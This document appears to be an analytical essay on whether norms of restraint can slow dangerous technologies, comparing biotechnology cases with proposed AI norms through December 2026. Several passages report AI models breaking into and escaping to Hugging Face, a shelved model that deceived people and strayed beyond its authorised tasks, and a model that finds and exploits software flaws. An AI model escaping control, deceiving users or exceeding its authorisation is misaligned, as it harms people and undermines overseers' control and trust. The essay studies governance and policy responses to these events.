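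By November 2026, both sides of the geoengineering debate were more active. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents a legal argument that existing international law already weighs against using geoengineering. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly see geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic advantage. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research concluding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This is more encouraging for anyone who wants a norm, because if only a few large powers could do it, those are the powers that need to agree.

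### What made early restraint possible

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not in all of them.

| | Few laboratories | Shared funders | Clear line | Delay cost little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Yes, but more each month | Largely, with NIH the most important | Yes, named types of experiment | Yes, no products existed |
| Heritable editing | No, many clinics could attempt it | Only for research | Yes, starting a pregnancy | Yes, most couples can choose among embryos |
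| Mirror life | Yes | Yes, mostly public money | Clear for organisms, disputed for earlier steps | Yes, most expected benefits need only the molecules |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes | Until recently | Disputed for small tests | Disputed, since warming continues |

Restraint seems to depend more on having a clear line and losing little by waiting than on having few laboratories, though four cases can't prove much. Solar geoengineering has few laboratories and the weakest norm of the four. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked the handful of physicists working on nuclear fission to stop publishing, so that Germany could not use their results. Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused, and the effort collapsed for the time being. The norm against heritable genome editing has held for eight years since the Chinese births, although many fertility clinics have the basic skills to break it. In that case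 the line is obvious and little is lost by waiting.

When researchers share a funder, it can turn a request for restraint into a condition of its grants without a new law, as NIH did for recombinant DNA research in 1976. This stops working once researchers can get private money, as they now can for embryo editing and geoengineering.

The timing at Asilomar was good because no industry yet depended on the techniques. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that there had "as yet been no practical application" of them, though it expresses confidence that there would be. Genentech, the first big company to use them, started fourteen months after the conference. When it sold shares to the public in October 1980, the price more than doubled within an hour. A moratorium proposed then would have met many more objections than the one in 1974.

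Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people should at least consider not building dangerous machines. Grace lists technologies that societies have slowed or given up, including human cloning, nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states and companies have delayed or abandoned many strategically promising technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases, but warned that many needed much more investigation.

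That warning matters because a technology can go unbuilt for reasons other than restraint. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber, then cancelled it in 1961 mainly because it was heavy, dangerous to its crew and less useful than missiles. Electric cars lost to petrol ones a century ago at least partly because batteries were poor. And people sometimes acted only after an accident, as with nuclear power. The two lists are therefore good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can, but much weaker evidence of how often a norm was the reason. Nobody has yet gone through all 160 cases to find out.

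One of Grace's examples suggests that restraint can last even when it may do great harm. American regulators kept vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, after some vaccinated children fell ill in a small trial in the 1960s. Strep A kills around half a million people a year. A vaccine might well have failed, but the delay could have led to an enormous number of deaths. Most of those at risk were poor people in other countries, who had no say in American drug regulation, and companies saw little profit in the vaccine. Restraint seems to depend on whether delay hurts the people with the power to end it.

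### Money and rivals

An obvious objection is that this research was easy to restrain compared with AI. The two American grants for mirror cells came to nearly $4 million, while the largest American technology companies spent well over $300 billion in 2025 on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. Governments have also not needed mirror bacteria to win battles or edited babies to meet their economic plans.

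This objection is largely right. AI companies have already passed the point that biology reached in 1980, so the fact that biologists stopped in 1974 does not show that AI companies could stop now. But the objection treats commercial pressure as prior to the norm and independent of it. A norm that arrives early can keep that pressure low, so that afterwards there seems never to have been any. Many parents would pay a great deal for genetic engineering that protected their children from disease, and some would pay for taller or cleverer children. Grace points out that genetic engineering of humans could also make countries more competitive, yet hardly any have pursued it. For years investors stayed away at least partly because the work was disreputable and, in many countries, illegal. Price and Tannenwald made the same point about poison gas, which armies neglected partly because of its reputation.

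Military rivalry has been present in these cases too. The Soviet Union used genetic engineering to develop weapons while Western biologists debated safety rules. Kalra and colleagues think some governments might pursue mirror life because they believe they could control it as a weapon. They still advise the United States to commit clearly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying to.

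They can give that advice because a country that made mirror bacteria first would be exposed to them like everyone else, so a country gives up no advantage by not being first. The same would be true of superintelligence if its developers were convinced that nobody could control it, as some researchers are. Others, including many of the people building it, expect that the first country or company to build it carefully enough will gain more than anyone has ever gained from a technology. An argument did persuade biologists who had hoped to make a mirror cell to change their minds within a few years, but they had only a few million dollars in grants at stake.

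## Norms against dangerous AI so far

By December 2026, people had proposed norms against each of the four acts that "dangerous AI" most often refers to: letting machines choose which people to attack, giving a machine control over nuclear launch, building superintelligence, and letting AI systems build their successors without human oversight. The first three proposals, and part of the fourth, predate July 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Public statements are weak evidence of a norm, though, so what the governments and companies concerned have given up matters more.

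### Machines that choose human targets

A coalition of campaign groups, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in London in April 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. The next year, governments began discussing such weapons in Geneva under the convention that had produced the ban on blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

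In March 2021 a UN panel reported that a drone in Libya might have attacked retreating soldiers on its own the year before. The panel did not say whether anyone had died, and few people remember the episode. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) credits the report with making UN talks on such weapons more urgent, but governments agreed that December only to continue the talks.

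Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 governments told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair kept revising a single document. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, and all 128 members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

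On 21 November 2026, after arguing overnight over a few words, the convention's members gave the experts two years to draft international rules but put off deciding whether the rules would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the two sides. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding treaty, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A pro-treaty diplomat quoted in that article called the outcome "disappointing but could have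 been much worse".

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts about half the world's states as supporters, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively proposed as a tipping point for norms. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on the weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). But a norm against these weapons cannot achieve its purpose without the main military powers. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026.

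None of these powers has given up a weapon it wanted. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that both sides in the Ukraine war have used AI-assisted drones to find targets and even attack them. Google did make a sacrifice for a while. After its employees protested in 2018, it let a Pentagon contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

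Governments also make few excuses for departing from the norm of human control over weapons. In 2023 a Russian diplomat quoted by CIGI acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, but said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." A government that felt bound by the norm would have insisted that its weapons were under human control. American officials come closer to that. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With this wording, officials permit autonomous weapons but concede that humans should be involved somehow.

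Some observers want to move the talks outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. That would probably produce a stronger treaty, but fewer of the countries that make the weapons would join. Britain and France gave up landmines even though they had made them, but the armies now fighting with drones are more likely to be adding autonomy, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

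### Human control of nuclear launch

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024)). The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement together before (The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). AI had caused no serious incident by then, and certainly none involving nuclear weapons.

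Biden and Xi's agreement not to give AI control over nuclear weapons was also an easy promise to make. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Sullivan said neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI, and that he called human control a good place to start because the proposition was straightforward. The delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 also thought they were giving up nothing, and their rule was useful later. A launch rule could become harder to keep if faster missiles left leaders so little time that automation looked attractive.

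The pledge covers the decision but not the information behind it. An AI system could interpret the radar data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information. Stanislav Petrov was useful in 1983 because he doubted the computer's warning. An officer who approved every recommendation would meet the wording of the pledge but add no protection.

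American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 20th that President Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent's fuller version, that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (The Trump administration uses the word for advanced AI in general.)

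This agreement is broader than the 2024 pledge because it also covers major military actions that aren't nuclear, but it is much vaguer. A drone picking out and killing one soldier would probably not count as major. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The morning after Bessent spoke, the Geneva conference ended without a treaty mandate, partly because the United States opposed one.

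The nuclear powers also seem reluctant to let other countries write the rule. In the autumn of 2025 a General Assembly committee voted on two resolutions about military AI. The general one passed by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The one on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

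Even so, this norm comes nearest of the four to being taken for granted. In 2019 two American defence scholars proposed an automated system that could order a nuclear response if an attack left leaders no time. The general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, an enthusiast for military AI, singled out nuclear command as the one area where he would hesitate. The Arms Control Association's *UN members discuss AI military domain* (2026) reports that numerous participants at UN talks in Geneva that year stressed that humans must decide on nuclear use, though they reached no consensus on what to do about it. Officials who argue the opposite are hard to find. Nobody has publicly breached the norm, so nobody has had occasion to condemn or excuse a breach.

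### Not building superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited living scientists, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

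The statement's wording makes this a conditional norm, like the one on heritable genome editing that scientists adopted in 2015. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. As with embryo editing, developers may eventually claim to have met the condition, and the statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

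Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. A prohibition would also be hard to enforce. Without an agreed test for superintelligence, a company could keep making more capable models and deny that any of them was superintelligent. Governments would also have to monitor the world's largest computing centres, and some critics fear the power this would give governments more than they fear AI.

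Most of the statement's signatories had never planned to build superintelligence, so they gave up nothing by opposing it. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed. The *Science* article on mirror life was stronger in this respect, because several of its authors had hoped to make a mirror cell.

The companies that want to build superintelligence say so openly. Meta named a division after it in 2025, and one start-up is called Safe Superintelligence, which according to the Center for AI Safety was about to receive an investment from Nvidia in the summer of 2026. Governments that used poison gas denied it or made excuses, whereas an AI company that announces superintelligence as its goal can expect to attract investors. Judged by whether companies hide or excuse the pursuit of superintelligence, there was no norm against building it in December 2026, although there was a large campaign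 to establish one.

### The terms of "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, people who build frontier AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short and cautious letter. It describes a real risk that automated AI research will make AI improve faster than people can understand or control, and says that society "may need the option to buy time". Competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing down together. The letter therefore asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools (*Pacing the Frontier* (2026)).

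The AI workers who signed the letter are not yet asking anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don’t want a pause" but do want to be able to have one. So the letter does not state a rule of conduct. A norm would need one, such as "do not let AI systems design their successors faster than people can check the results", and the signatories have not promised that.

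The letter still drew prominent signatories, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior safety staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed this one and said that it would be negligent not to have a plan. The number of signatories had grown to 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

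Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count by company from the first day:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The employee counts come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing. The great majority of employees did not sign, though some may never have seen the letter.

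Most signatories risked little by signing, because their employers approved. OpenAI even helped shape the wording, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some people evidently thought there was a risk, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous that evening, when akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

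Critics attacked the letter from both sides. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought it too soft. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Soares also doubted that the letter's "security measures" could contain a self-improving system. Opponents of regulation called any international agreement a step towards tyranny, or suspected the companies of seeking profit. Mowshowitz defends the letter's vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

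### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals American legislators had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act was the first, but Representative Lori Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the proposals in Congress, this comes closest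 to what the letter's signatories say the world may need.

None of these is law, so no company has had to give anything up because of them. They are also evidence about law more than about norms, though the companies' support for the letter suggests that they would believe in such a law to some extent, at least until one of its limits threatened a product.

### The model OpenAI held back

The best candidate for a real sacrifice came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping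 to the tasks it was authorised to do.

OpenAI gave up revenue by not selling a model it had already spent heavily to train, and it gave safety as the reason. This is better evidence of a norm than any open letter. But the sacrifice was small, because OpenAI still had an earlier GPT-6 model to sell and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also dislike models that deceive them and exceed their instructions, so a company might have made the same decision for commercial reasons alone. Another embarrassment like the attack on Hugging Face would also have hurt OpenAI's business.

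The decision also concerned release, but the norm the letter's signatories have in mind would restrict what companies do with models internally, long before customers see them. There is a little more evidence of internal restrictions. Nolan reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. Both steps slowed research as well as sales, but OpenAI took them in response to a security breach, and it is not clear how long the pause lasted.

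Earlier in the summer, the American government had placed heavier burdens on AI companies. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies had little choice, so their compliance isn't evidence of what they believe to be right.

### Whether one company can stop alone

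METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

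This pace gives a rough estimate of how far a company would fall behind by stopping. If one company stops while its rivals keep to the trend, then after *m* months the rivals' models can handle tasks 2 to the power *m*/3.6 times as long as its own. A month's pause gives them a lead of about 21 percent, which the company can probably make up. After six months the ratio is about 3, and after a year it is 10. So it is not surprising that OpenAI could hold back one model for a few weeks, and this is little evidence of whether it could stop for a year.

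The same calculation applies to governments. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after the law passed, enough time for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, if the trend continues. Regulators would also need a reliable way to measure progress in order to limit its pace, and METR finds this harder as models improve.

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. If this is right, a company would break an agreement to slow down even if it knew the others were keeping it, and only penalties would stop it. But many signatories describe something closer to an assurance game, in which each player would rather hold back as long as the others do, and races only for fear that they won't. Players in that position need reliable information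 about what the others are doing more than they need penalties.

We can't tell from the letter which game the companies are in, since a company that planned to cheat would also sign. One simple test is whether the laboratories start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that he wanted them to do this. Companies in an assurance game would have good reason to do so. They would share figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems, and let outsiders check them. But Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, pointed out that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

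### The four norms compared

Judged by the four signs of a formed norm, the candidates look like this in December 2026:

| Norm | Stated by those it binds | Costs accepted | Condemnation or excuses | Taken for granted | Under way before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines that choose human targets | By about half of states, but not the main military powers | None by those powers | Few excuses | No | Yes, from 2013 |
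| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes, by the United States and China among others | Almost none | No breach to judge by | Largely | Yes, from 2022 |
| No superintelligence | No, mostly by outsiders | None | No, companies advertise the goal | No | Yes, from 2025 |
| Limits on automated AI research | In part, as a wish to be able to slow down | Small and brief | No, companies report the automation openly | No | Partly, from June 2026 |

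Of the four, only human control of nuclear launch looks like a norm, and it is strong because it forbids something hardly anybody wants. The campaign on autonomous weapons has run the longest and most governments support it, but the disagreement of a few well-armed countries has mattered more. Company leaders moved faster on automated research than on anything else, going from almost no public support for a slowdown to a joint letter within a few months.

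Every one of these efforts started before the public had heard of a serious AI incident, so people can begin building norms without a disaster. But none of them had persuaded a powerful government or company to give up something it valued, and someone who thinks a disaster must come first could reasonably argue that such concessions are what count.

### Why the companies changed their minds

The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious explanation for the letter. Nolan writes that it appears to have caused widespread alarm inside the laboratories. Altman, who had long favoured moving fast, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Given the psychology of near misses, one would expect this reaction from someone who had nearly been responsible for something worse.

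But the change had started earlier. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In response, the government began taking part in decisions about which models companies could release. On 4 June, six weeks before anyone outside the companies knew that models had escaped, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

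These dates favour a second explanation, that the models' rapid improvement alarmed the people who work with them. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote in the letter's comments that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". The signatures by company also fit this explanation. Half of those in the first day's count came from Anthropic, which had already called for a way to pause. If the incident had been the main cause, one might expect more from OpenAI, whose models carried out the best-known attack. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so its employees might have signed in larger numbers whatever happened that summer.

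Mythos and the escapes are hard to separate because both showed what models could do. The escaped models got into Hugging Face using the kind of skill that Anthropic had announced in April. Someone who thinks near misses matter can also count Mythos as one, though nothing had gone wrong.

A third possibility is that insiders' warnings changed other people's minds. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Politicians may take such a statement seriously when it comes from someone whose employer profits from speed. The public seems harder to persuade this way, since executives' warnings didn't convince the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups.

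Worry about jobs and data centres explains a different part of the shift. It gave legislators a reason to be seen acting on AI, because voters had complained about electricity bills and lost work long before most had heard of recursive self-improvement. It can hardly explain why employees of the companies that build the data centres asked for help in slowing down. Some opponents of the letter still accused its supporters of allying with the protesters.

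The signatories may also have acted partly out of self-interest. By late July the government was already suspending and delaying models under few published rules, and a company in that position might well prefer a predictable system that also bound its competitors. The signatories could still have been sincere. Chief executives who are sincerely afraid would act the same way if, as Russell describes, they would like to disarm but cannot do so alone.

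The incident probably brought the letter more signatures and attention, and perhaps OpenAI's support, but Anthropic had changed its position before the incident. Researchers could learn more by asking signatories when they made up their minds. It would be better to ask soon, because people tend to remember a dramatic event as the moment they changed their minds.

### The view that restraint would be a mistake

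Many people oppose norms against dangerous AI. For autonomous weapons, they argue that a machine does not panic or take revenge, so it might follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. They add that a ban now would stop armies from finding out whether it does. The argument is weak because it depends on how commanders use the weapons, and on whether anyone can say who is responsible when one kills the wrong people.

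The case against slowing frontier AI starts with AI's benefits. One signatory of the letter at OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, reassured readers that he still supported eliminating death and disease. If advanced AI could prevent 10 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean about 10 million more deaths. On the same crude accounting, which counts only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion of us by more than about 0.12 percentage points. People who take the danger seriously think a delay would easily meet that condition, but others can answer that nobody has shown it would lower the risk at all, since companies might waste the time or less careful ones might catch up.

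They can also say that the risk itself is unproven. Soares puts the range of expert opinion at 2 to more than 90 percent, which suggests that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk. That is a better reason to distrust any particular figure than to go ahead, since even 2 percent is much higher than 0.12 percent, and nobody can measure the risk of extinction by letting it happen. However, the harm observed so far was limited to break-ins and stolen data, and sceptics can fairly ask how researchers infer a risk of extinction from that.

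The financial stakes make these arguments more persuasive to governments. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown that disappointed investors could hurt even people who have never used AI. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down, particularly because Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and that can't be recalled under any agreement.

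Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a different objection in the *Wall Street Journal* that summer. The Center for AI Safety quotes him as saying it is dangerous to believe that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". Limits on AI research need somebody to enforce them, and whoever decides which companies may proceed would have great influence over the others. Meta's chief scientist nevertheless signed the letter. The two positions are compatible if several governments share control of the tools for slowing down, but nobody had yet designed an arrangement that both the US and Chinese governments would trust.
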